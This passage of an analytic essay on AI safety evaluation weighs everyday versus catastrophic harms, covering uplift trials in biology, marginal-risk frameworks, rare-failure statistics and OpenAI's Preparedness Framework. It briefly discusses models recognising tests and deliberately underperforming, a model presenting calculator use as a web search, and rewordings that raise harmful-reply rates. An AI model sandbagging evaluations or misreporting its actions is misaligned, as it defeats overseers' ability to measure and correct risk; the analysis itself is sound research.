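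A slow harm may leave more time for correction, but only if somebody notices it early enough. Fisher and Krutilla discuss chlorofluorocarbons, gases once common in refrigerators. Most of the gas escaped only after people scrapped their refrigerators, and skin cancers from the damaged ozone layer appeared later still. By the time anyone could observe the full effects, further damage was already on its way. Lost skills and entrenched discrimination may follow a similar course. OpenAI's framework for severe risks covers harms that are "instantaneous or irremediable", and "irremediable" could in principle apply to slow harms too.

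*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes separate precautionary principles for irreversible and catastrophic harms, and evaluators should also keep the two ideas separate. Irreversibility is a reason to test for a rare catastrophe if the model could do most of the damage before its developer could correct it, or if tests could resolve an important uncertainty before the developer publishes the weights. The permanence of death is not a reason to prioritise catastrophes, because deaths by suicide are just as permanent. The difficulty of rebuilding a society is a reason to prioritise testing for some catastrophes, but it is also a reason to monitor slow, everyday harms for years after release.

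## How much harm the model adds

Some people who get a bad reply in a crisis would have come to harm without the chatbot, and some attackers would have managed with textbooks and a search engine. An evaluator who blames the model for all of these cases overstates what the model adds. Counterfactual uplift leaves them out:

counterfactual uplift = harm with the model − harm without it

The fourth reason people give for putting extra evaluation effort into rare catastrophes is that a model might add little to common harms and a great deal to rare ones. People were in despair long before chatbots existed, but hardly anyone could make a biological weapon.

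### The choice of baseline

Researchers call the situation without the model the baseline, and they can choose from several. Suppose a novice succeeds at a dangerous task 1% of the time with no tools, 4% with the tools of 2021, 5% with a present-day search engine, 9% with the best rival model and 10% with the new model. The new model's uplift is nine percentage points over no tools, six over the tools of 2021, five over the search engine and one over the rival.

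Developers disagree about which comparison to make. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, rates a model's biological and chemical abilities as "High" if the model gives novices meaningful help beyond what they could get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with similar open-weight models. It rates Beam's risk as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, meaning that Beam does not materially add to the threats those models already pose. The same model could therefore be rated "High" by OpenAI's standard and "Limited" by Reflection's.

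### The marginal-risk framework

Much of the current debate goes back to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines marginal risk as the additional risk of deliberate misuse that models with published weights create, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. It assesses this risk with a six-step framework adapted from computer security.

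The analyst first describes the threat, including who would misuse the model, with what resources and how. For scams, this might be a lone fraudster who writes emails tailored to each victim. Second, the analyst finds out how much of this fraud happens without open models, and third, lists existing defences, such as spam filters. The fourth step is to look for evidence that open models add to the harm. They may add little if filters catch a scam email whether a person or a model wrote it. Fifth, the analyst considers how easily people could defend against the added harm, and sixth, states the assumptions and uncertainties.

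Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They stress that an incomplete analysis is not enough to show that open models increase harm, though it does not make a study wrong.

They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities to be low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use models too. They judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because open models let people without special skills make images of a specific person, and nobody can withdraw models that run on an ordinary phone. The more everyday harm had the higher uplift, so the argument from uplift does not always favour focusing on catastrophes.

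Their judgement about vulnerabilities assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. The OpenAI models that broke into AISI's well-protected test network in 2026 put that assumption in doubt, although their weights are not public. Estimates of marginal risk therefore need regular updating.

The framework spread quickly. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, restates its six steps, and Reflection says it applied a marginal-risk framework throughout its report on Beam. But according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

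### Trials in biology

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give a model to one randomly chosen group of people, withhold it from another and compare how they do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI tools, not even the AI summaries in search engines. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

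The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The first rate is 0.79 times the second, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to models more than doubling it.

The interval is wide because few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, they estimated that models raise success on a typical task 1.42-fold, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate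 steps they tracked. These results suggest a modest benefit but do not rule out that there was none.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. On one of the central tasks, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having made the right choices before the practical work began. Only 12 completed the task, which suggested that manual skill was the obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used an approach that could have worked. The rest had often gone wrong because the models gave them bad advice. The success rate in the practical part could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). People who choose correctly may also be better at the manual work, so the others might not have done as well even with a workable approach.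 But Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could find more uplift.

Trials of written or computer-based work have found much larger effects, though Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which models gave no significant advantage over the internet. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Their 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology problems. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus.

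*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, lists a trial by Anthropic with uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, but gives no interval for either. It also lists two small laboratory trials. One, with eight participants, found no evidence of uplift. The other, with ten, had inconclusive results that leaned towards the AI group. It was probably the pilot that *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes, in which the participants were employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biological laboratory.

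| Trial | Participants | Kind of work | Result with AI relative to internet only | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, main measure | 153 | Laboratory | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Hong and colleagues, pooled tasks | 153 | Laboratory | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Computer | 4.16 | 2.63 to 6.87 |

An evaluator who relied only on written tests would probably overestimate how much 2025 models helped in the laboratory. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second week and the last, participants with models became somewhat less confident in them, while participants without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

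### From a novice's success to an attack

Even an exact measurement of uplift in the laboratory would not give the probability of an attack. The harm that a model adds is

attempts per year × (chance of success with the model − chance without it) × deaths per success

A trial helps estimate only the difference in brackets, and only for part of the work. Hong and colleagues gave participants a safe, fully equipped laboratory and paid them for their time. A real attacker gets no such support and has to avoid arrest. A model may also increase the number of attempts, if people who would never have tried alone do so because help is available.

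In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and biologists what the trial implied for the risk of an outbreak in 2028 that people cause, by accident or on purpose, and that kills at least 100,000 people or costs $1 trillion. The median estimate was 0.3% before the results came out and 0.2% afterwards. This change was small given how far off most respondents had been about the trial itself, in which they had expected 27% of the novices with models to succeed, about five times the actual rate.

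Respondents also estimated the outbreak risk for imagined results of a later trial. With 5% of novices succeeding, the median was 0.3%, with 25% it was 0.7%, and with 50% it was 1.3%. These figures lie close to a straight line:

outbreak risk in % ≈ 0.2 + 0.02 × novices who succeed in %

If novices succeeded 5% of the time, their skill would account for about a third of the risk. The rest presumably comes from laboratory accidents, governments and trained attackers. This estimate summarizes opinions rather than measurements, but it shows why a fivefold rise in novices' success rate wouldn't necessarily cause five times as many outbreaks.

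Models may add more risk by helping trained people than by helping novices. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that uplift for experts comes first and matters more for existential risk. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A small relative gain for an expert can also be larger in absolute terms than a big relative gain for a novice. Raising an expert's chance of success from 50% to 55% adds five percentage points, while raising a novice's tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, adds less than one. Hong and colleagues found no sign that more experienced participants gained more, but they could check this on only one task, and all their participants were close to beginners.

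The trial is therefore some evidence that the models of mid-2025 had not made this work easy for beginners. But Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) warn against relying on inexperience in the laboratory as a protection in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. No laboratory trial of this size exists yet for the models of late 2026.

### Users in crisis

Common harms need the same comparison, but there is less evidence for them. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* notes that this came to about 1.2 million people in October 2025.

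These figures measure exposure, meaning how many people in a crisis talk to the chatbot about it, not how many are in a crisis because of the chatbot. OpenAI points out that emotional distress exists in every society, so any service with this many users will have some who are suicidal. Suppose that 1.5% of people plan suicide at some point in a year and that such a period lasts five weeks on average. In any given week, about 0.14% of people would then be in such a period, whether or not chatbots existed. If all of them talked to ChatGPT about it, they would nearly account for OpenAI's figure.

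To get from exposure to the harm a model causes, an evaluator has to know how often the model replies badly and what difference those replies make. OpenAI's estimates do not cover what happened to users afterwards. The replies are also hard to judge. The clinicians who rated them for OpenAI agreed with one another in only 71% to 77% of cases.

Some conversations may also prevent harm. A person who would otherwise have told nobody may get the number of a crisis line and call it. In the invented example, the chatbot acceptably handles nine million of its 10 million conversations a year with people in distress. If one in 5,000 of those nine million prevented a death, the model would save 1,800 lives a year. Its uplift for this category would then be negative even if it had caused all 1,000 deaths that follow a bad reply.

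### The invented example with uplift

So far the invented example has treated every death that followed a failure as caused by the model, which gives 1,000 deaths a year in the common category and 100 in the rare one. Suppose instead that only 10% of the deaths in the common category and 50% in the rare category would not have happened without the model. The model then adds 100 deaths a year through bad replies and 50 through biological weapons. If the percentages are reversed, it adds 500 and 10. The table divides ten units of evaluation effort as before, with k = 0.1 for the common category and 1 for the rare one.

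| Share due to the model (common, rare) | Deaths added, common | Deaths added, rare | Units for common | Units for rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 100% | 1,000 | 100 | 9.1 | 0.9 |
| 10%, 50% | 100 | 50 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| 50%, 10% | 500 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The rare category would overtake the common one only if its share of harm due to the model were more than ten times as large. Neither share is known. If a model multiplies the chance of success by r and the number of attempts stays the same, the share due to the model is 1 − 1/r, so a share of 50% means the model doubles an attacker's chances. The pooled estimate of Hong and colleagues would imply a share of 30%, and the upper end of their interval would imply 62%. There is no comparable trial for bad replies to people in distress.

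Uplift may also be the wrong quantity for dividing evaluation effort, because testing at best improves the model and does not remove it. Of the 1,000 people who die after a bad reply, 100 would have lived if the chatbot had not existed. Another 400 might have died without it but lived if it had replied well. Better testing could then save up to 500 people, five times the number of deaths the model adds.

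Little such gain is possible with a biological attack, because the best reply to the attacker is usually a refusal, which leaves the attacker no better off than without the model. Testing can therefore avert only the 50 deaths that the model adds, though it could avert more if the developer reported the attacker to the police in time. Otherwise, the ratio between the two categories is again ten to one, and the best split is again 9.1 units to 0.9.

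A developer might answer that it has a stronger duty not to cause deaths than to prevent deaths it did not cause. Many people share this view, and it would justify using the smaller figure. But an evaluator who wants to save as many lives as possible should compare the present model with a repaired one. Comparing the present model with no model is more useful for deciding whether to release it.

### When several models would each suffice

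Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, and attackers with access to any one of them cause 50 more expected deaths a year than they would with none. If one company withdraws its model, the attackers switch to another and the expected deaths stay the same. Each model's uplift is therefore zero, and the five uplifts add up to zero. But if all five companies withdrew their models, there would be 50 fewer expected deaths a year. Philosophers call such a harm overdetermined, because any one of several causes is enough to produce it.

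This is a serious problem for the use of uplift. Each company can correctly show that its own model makes no difference, and nobody tests for a harm that the models cause together. One could assign each company a fifth of the deaths, so that the shares add up to the total. But that share does not measure what a company's own tests will achieve. Its tests and safeguards save nobody if the other four companies do nothing, and save all 50 people if the other four have already acted.

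A public institute that tests the models of all five companies should therefore count the 50 deaths of their joint uplift. A single company also has good reason to count them if its efforts make the others, or a legislature, more likely to follow. In practice, one model's uplift is rarely exactly zero, because rival models may refuse more often, cost more or be harder to run.

Common harms, too, might have happened without the model. Someone who gets a bad reply from one chatbot might have got an equally bad one from another. If an evaluator compares a model's help with weapons to the help rival models give, but compares its bad replies to a world without chatbots, the common harms will look worse relative to the weapons help than they are.

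A baseline of rival models also changes as new models are released. Suppose a developer ignores any relative increase below 10% in novices' chance of success, and each new model raises that chance by 9% over the last. After 27 releases, the chance is about ten times as high, although no single increase reached the limit. Reflection's comparison with similar open-weight models could drift in this way, because Beam becomes part of the baseline for the next release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that a comparison at release can't establish how much harm will follow, since users can train an open model further. It recommends deciding in advance which events should prompt a new comparison.

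OpenAI's 2021 baseline is fixed, but it becomes less informative with time. Once every new model clearly exceeds the tools of 2021, the comparison no longer helps evaluators decide which models need the most testing. It still shows how much AI has added in total, which the comparison with rivals does not show.

A clause on marginal risk in OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" abilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information that supports this claim.

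The condition about overall risk offers little protection when a harm would probably happen anyway, because one more unprotected model adds almost nothing to the risk. The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the other developer is more effective. If two companies both followed it, they could not keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, but both could still lower them to just above the level of the least careful company in the market. The requirement also creates work for evaluators, since OpenAI would have to test the abilities and safeguards of a model it did not build.

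## What can be measured before release and what cannot

The fifth reason people give for putting extra evaluation effort into rare catastrophes is that tests before release may be the only chance to measure them. But people use "measure" to mean at least three things: finding how often a model misbehaves on typical prompts, finding what it can do when skilled testers push it, and tracking what its use does to people over months or years. A harm may be easy to measure in one of these ways and nearly impossible in another.

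### Misbehavior on typical prompts

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI replays old conversations with a new model to estimate how often it will misbehave after release. The researchers sample recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model checks this reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After the release, the researchers repeat the count on real traffic to see how accurate the estimates were. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

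According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the simulation's median estimate of a misbehavior's rate was off by a factor of 1.5. When the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of the cases that allowed a comparison, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 54%. The simulation also avoids most of the problem of models recognizing tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost 100% of some traditional tests.

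The estimates can still be badly wrong. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search. It did so 21 times as often in real use as the simulation had predicted. Over all 20 categories, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

OpenAI does not expect the method to detect behavior rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. The invented chatbot gives a bad reply to a person in distress in one of every 10,000 conversations, so a sample of a million conversations would contain about 100 such replies, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. The chatbot gives real help with a biological weapon in one of every 100 million conversations, so the same sample would have a 99% chance of containing none.

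### What a clean result shows

A test without failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the probability that n independent tests all pass is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

This falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n clean tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore

p ≈ 3/n

To rule out a rate of harmful replies above one in a million, an evaluator needs about three million tests with no harmful replies. If the true rate were any higher, that result would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. An expert who spent one minute on each reply would need about 28 years of full-time work to check them all. An automatic grader is faster, but if it wrongly flagged one safe reply in 1,000, somebody would have to sort through about 3,000 false alarms.

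Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares eight widely used test sets with this standard. Seven are large enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100. The largest has 2,100 prompts, so finding no failures would not rule out rates below about 1 in 700. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a set of 520 prompts would show no failures 59% of the time.

The number of clean tests an evaluator needs also depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a model is equally likely to have a failure rate of p or half of p, and only the higher rate is unacceptable. Let L be the cost of releasing an unacceptable model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. By Kaur's formula, a clean result justifies release if

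n ≥ 2 ln(L) / p

With L = 100 and p = 1 in 10,000, this requires about 92,000 tests. The number would rise only 2.5-fold if a mistaken release were 1,000 times as harmful, but 1,000-fold if the failure were 1,000 times as rare. Rare catastrophes are therefore hard to rule out by counting failures in tests mainly because they are rare, and much less because they are severe.

The formulas assume independent tests, but evaluators often write many prompts from one template. If a set consists of groups of m similar prompts whose results have a correlation of ρ, it is worth roughly

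n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent tests. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the three million tests become about ten million.

A clean result also can't be used to estimate the failure rate on prompts unlike those in the test. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, 75 harmful requests in English and got no unsafe replies, which puts the upper bound on the rate of unsafe replies at about 4%. In Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, the same requests drew 35 unsafe replies out of 375, or 9.3%. Errors in machine translation or automatic grading could account for some of these, but the English bound probably doesn't hold for all users.

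### Estimating rates below what a test can count

Several research groups have tried to estimate how often rare failures occur without running millions of tests. Their methods use the variation in a model's answers to the same prompt. A prompt that has produced only safe replies may still have a small probability of producing a harmful one, and that probability is more informative than a pass or fail result.

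Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this probability for each prompt in a small test and then extrapolate to the worst prompt in a much larger set. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. They find that it approximately follows

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−β)

where C and β are constants fitted to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts draws a harmful reply once in a million tries, and the worst of 1,000 once in 10,000. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies it by two thirds. The worst of 100,000 prompts should then draw a harmful reply about once in 60 tries.

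Jones and colleagues tested versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku on dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In most of these experiments, they estimated the probability that the model would produce a fixed harmful text, which takes less computation than estimating the probability of any useful answer. They also assumed that later prompts would resemble the test prompts, but a real attacker will change tactics when a request fails.

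*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a model will give a harmful reply to a given prompt. It uses importance sampling, drawing replies from a modified model that fails more often. On five open-weight models, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. Such estimates are needed because sampling one reply per request can miss harmful behavior. When Llama-3.1-8B replied once to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% drew a harmful answer, but with 10,000 replies per request, 74% drew at least one.

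A method from October 2026 can estimate lower failure rates, down to about 1 in 100,000, from roughly 1,000 labeled replies (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*). Direct counting can take hundreds of thousands. In tests on versions of the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of a direct count. One version had been given safety training to stop it from writing a certain kind of insecure code. Two thousand attempts usually produced no failures either before or after the training, so a simple count could not show whether it had helped. The method requires access to the model from before and after the training, which outside evaluators of a closed model usually lack.

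All of these estimates depend on the prompts the researchers assume. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without changing its meaning. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful reply was about 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst rewording, although nobody could confirm the first figure by counting. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often artificial prompts make models write extremely long or repetitive replies. Replies reached at least 20,000 tokens (word fragments) for 1.3% of the prompts with GPT-5.4 and about 0.03% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the researchers generated the prompts for open-weight models differently, some estimates changed by a factor of up to about 100. They warn against reading these figures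 as rates in real use.

If the invented chatbot failed on 1 in 100,000 requests for help with a biological weapon and received 1,000 such requests a year, it would fail about once a century. But an attacker who could repeat a request 10,000 times would have almost a 10% chance of getting help. The failure rate also leaves out the chance that such help leads to an attack. The example assumes this chance is one in a million, but sampling the chatbot's replies can't measure it.

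### Capability tests as a substitute

Evaluators cannot count catastrophic misuse, so they usually test whether a model has the abilities that misuse would require. They often switch off its safeguards and have specialists try to get its best performance. If the model cannot help with such misuse, the number of attackers who ask does not matter, so a reliable negative result would remove the need to estimate frequency.

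Such a test can be much more informative than a long list of fixed prompts. In an example of Kaur's, a team's procedure finds a dangerous ability in 90% of the models that have it and raises a false alarm for 10% of those that do not. If the team finds nothing, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold. Lowering the odds that much with fixed prompts would take about 4,400 clean results, assuming that a dangerous model fails on one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model on one in 2,000. But if the procedure raised a false alarm for 85% of models without the ability, finding nothing would lower the odds only 1.5-fold. Evaluators can estimate the detection rate by trying the procedure on a model known to have the ability, but Kaur notes that almost no laboratory publishes this rate.

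Capability tests can make a model look safer than it is, for example if the model recognizes the test and deliberately does badly. The detection rate would then be unreliable too, because testers may have measured it on a model that tried its best. Even without deception, attackers may later find better tools or prompts than the testers had.

The tests can also overstate a danger. Written biology tests, for example, probably overstated the danger from AI models' help with laboratory work. An evaluator who relied on such tests might demand a filter that blocks useful medical answers and prevents few attacks. A positive result does not give the probability of an attack, so it is mainly a reason for the developer to test the safeguards next.

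### Effects on people over time

Some harms do not appear in any single reply. A person can become emotionally dependent on a chatbot through months of pleasant conversations, and a student can lose a skill while getting correct answers every day. Bengio and colleagues report that there is little long-term research on how AI affects people's autonomy, and that researchers have limited access to data on real use.

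*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a randomized trial in which 183 participants either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. The researchers found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

This result is evidence against a large average effect within three weeks, but the trial could easily have missed a smaller or rarer one. If the two groups were about equal in size, it had an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. For the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.1, it would have needed about 1,600 people per group. By the 3/n rule, even if none of the roughly 90 people with a companion had become severely dependent, the upper bound on the rate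 of severe dependence would be about 3%, or 27 million people in a service with 900 million weekly users.

Studies without random assignment can cover more people and longer periods, but their results are hard to interpret. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of AI companions to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. Loneliness may also lead people to start using a companion. *CoMPASS* (2026), which presents a test of how chatbots respond to one-sided attachment, cites studies that associate companions with more loneliness and others in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did.

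The evidence that AI can reduce learning is stronger. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a 2025 trial that gave a GPT-4 mathematics tutor to a random subset of about 1,000 high-school students. While they had the tutor, these students did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but they did 17% worse on a later exam that they took without it. An evaluator who measured only the practice problems would have recorded a large benefit. But in a 2026 trial with 968 participants, people practiced empathic communication themselves while an AI judged and guided them, and they improved considerably. Whether AI reduces learning therefore seems to depend on how it helps, which a developer can change.

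It is harder to show that experienced workers lose skills they already have. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) discusses a study of doctors who look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI assistance, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterward. But the study covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in relevant ways, and other measures of performance did not fall significantly.

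Developers could run short trials before release, but a year-long study cannot inform the release of a model that its developer replaces after six months. They can instead test for a warning sign. *CoMPASS* simulates a user who withdraws from other people and comes to depend almost entirely on the chatbot, and measures whether the model encourages this. Like a capability test for misuse, it measures a substitute for the harm rather than the harm itself. A model that passes could still make people dependent in less obvious ways.

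### Whether effort should follow measurability

Effort spent testing for a harm that nobody can measure may be wasted, because a test prevents harm only if it can inform a decision. A developer that can measure a failure rate can also check whether a fix worked, and others can hold the developer to the result.

If evaluators always focus on the harms that are easiest to test, they may never learn how large the others are, and people can mistake an unmeasured harm for a small one. A survey of 210 safety benchmarks found that most report only pass or fail rates, which are simple to produce but omit severity. Some developers include a category of harm in their safety frameworks only if it can be measured. Gaikwad compares the problem to that of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen. Manufacturers had calibrated them mostly on people with light skin. Decades after the devices came into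 use, a study found that they missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients, a disparity that more tests on light-skinned people would not have revealed.

Measurability does not consistently favor either everyday harms or catastrophes:

| Harm | What evaluators can measure before release | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Bad replies to people in distress | Failure rate in replayed conversations | What happens to the person afterwards |
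| Help with biological weapons | The model's abilities and the strength of its safeguards | Number of attackers and their chance of success |
| Emotional dependence and loss of skill | Replies that encourage dependence, short-term learning | Effects over years |
| Concentration of power in AI companies | Very little | Almost everything |

An evaluator who considered only measurability would favor the first two harms over the last two, although each pair contains an everyday harm and a possible catastrophe. Evaluators therefore have good reason to test for some catastrophes before release, because they are hard to observe afterward, but this does not justify giving catastrophes in general a larger share of all evaluation effort. For slow everyday harms, studies of real users are likely to be more informative than any test before release.

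Evaluators can also make a harm easier to measure, as AISI did when it built its well-protected test network. Suppose that two categories each cause 1,000 expected deaths a year, and that testing reduces deaths faster in one (k = 0.1) than in the other (k = 0.01), which lacks good tests. An evaluator with ten units of effort a year does best by putting them all into the first category, which averts 632 deaths. If it instead spends three units on developing better tests for the second category, and these raise that category's k to 0.1, the remaining seven units, divided equally, avert 591 deaths that year. In every later year, ten units divided equally avert 787. Over the first two years, developing the tests therefore averts 114 more deaths than putting everything into the first category, provided that the research succeeds and the new tests still work on the next models.

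## Criteria that exclude a category altogether

An evaluator who accepts that severity, irreversibility, uplift and measurability all matter still has to decide how to combine them. One way is to score each category of harm on every factor and add up the scores, with a weight w for each factor:

total = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Another is to set a minimum t for each factor and drop every category that misses even one of them:

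include only if x₁ ≥ t₁ and x₂ ≥ t₂ and …

Strength on one factor can offset weakness on another in a weighted sum, but not when a category must meet a separate condition on each factor. Suppose one category scores 3 out of 10 for severity and 10 for measurability, and another scores 6 for both. With equal weights, the first ranks higher, by 13 points to 12. If the minimum is 5 for each factor, the first is excluded because of its severity score.

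Expected harm resembles the weighted sum in that a high frequency can offset a low severity. The table below applies both approaches to the invented chatbot and adds one category, an accident with a one in a billion chance each year of killing a million people. The conditions are that evaluators can measure the relevant ability and that a single event could kill thousands.

| Category | Expected deaths per year | Measurable | One event could kill thousands | Result |
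|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad replies to people in distress | 1,000 | Yes | No | Excluded |
| Help with biological weapons | 100 | Yes | Yes | Included |
| Very improbable accident | 0.001 | Yes | Yes | Included |

Neither condition includes probability, so they exclude the category with about 90% of the expected deaths and keep one with a millionth as many.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI selects categories by conditions in its Preparedness Framework, whose second version dates from April 2025. It makes a capability a "Tracked Category", which it measures for every major new model, if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

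- **Plausible:** it is possible to identify a causal pathway from the capability to a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** a plausible scenario would lead to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, with those resources or at that cost using existing tools, such as those of 2021.
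- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that a capability counts only if it meets all five criteria. OpenAI tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research.

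OpenAI's criteria include no minimum probability. "Plausible" requires only a causal pathway, which even a one-in-a-billion accident could have. OpenAI considers likelihood later, when it decides whether its safeguards are sufficient.

Requiring all five also makes the list sensitive to doubt about each criterion. If an evaluator is 80% sure that a risk meets each one, and the doubts are independent, the chance that it meets all five is 33%. For capabilities it already tracks, OpenAI has treated a model as having reached a dangerous level when it could not rule that out. But a risk that OpenAI cannot yet measure rigorously becomes at most a "Research Category", which gets further study without the same routine tests.

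The criteria do not appear to have changed since. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the framework, and Constantin (2026) reported on the planned rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The changes OpenAI described concern monitoring, alignment and security during training, not the choice of categories. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework when it rated the Astra model's cyber abilities as "Critical". The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November 2026 include no new version.

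### Persuasion as a test case

The framework used to cover persuasion, the danger that people use a model to manipulate others on a large scale, for example to swing an election. OpenAI removed it in April 2025 because such risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not specify which criterion they fail. The answer depends on how strictly one reads each of them:

| Criterion | Reading that includes persuasion | Reading that excludes it |
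|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Mass manipulation could lead to political violence or war | The pathway has too many uncertain steps |
| Measurable | Experiments can show how far a model changes people's beliefs | Those experiments cannot show whether it could swing an election |
| Severe | Violence that follows from manipulation could kill thousands | A manipulated election kills nobody directly and has no agreed price |
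| Net new | One person could hold tailored conversations with millions at little cost | Governments and parties spread propaganda long before 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Successful manipulation can remove people's wish to correct it | Journalists, courts and political opponents have time to respond |

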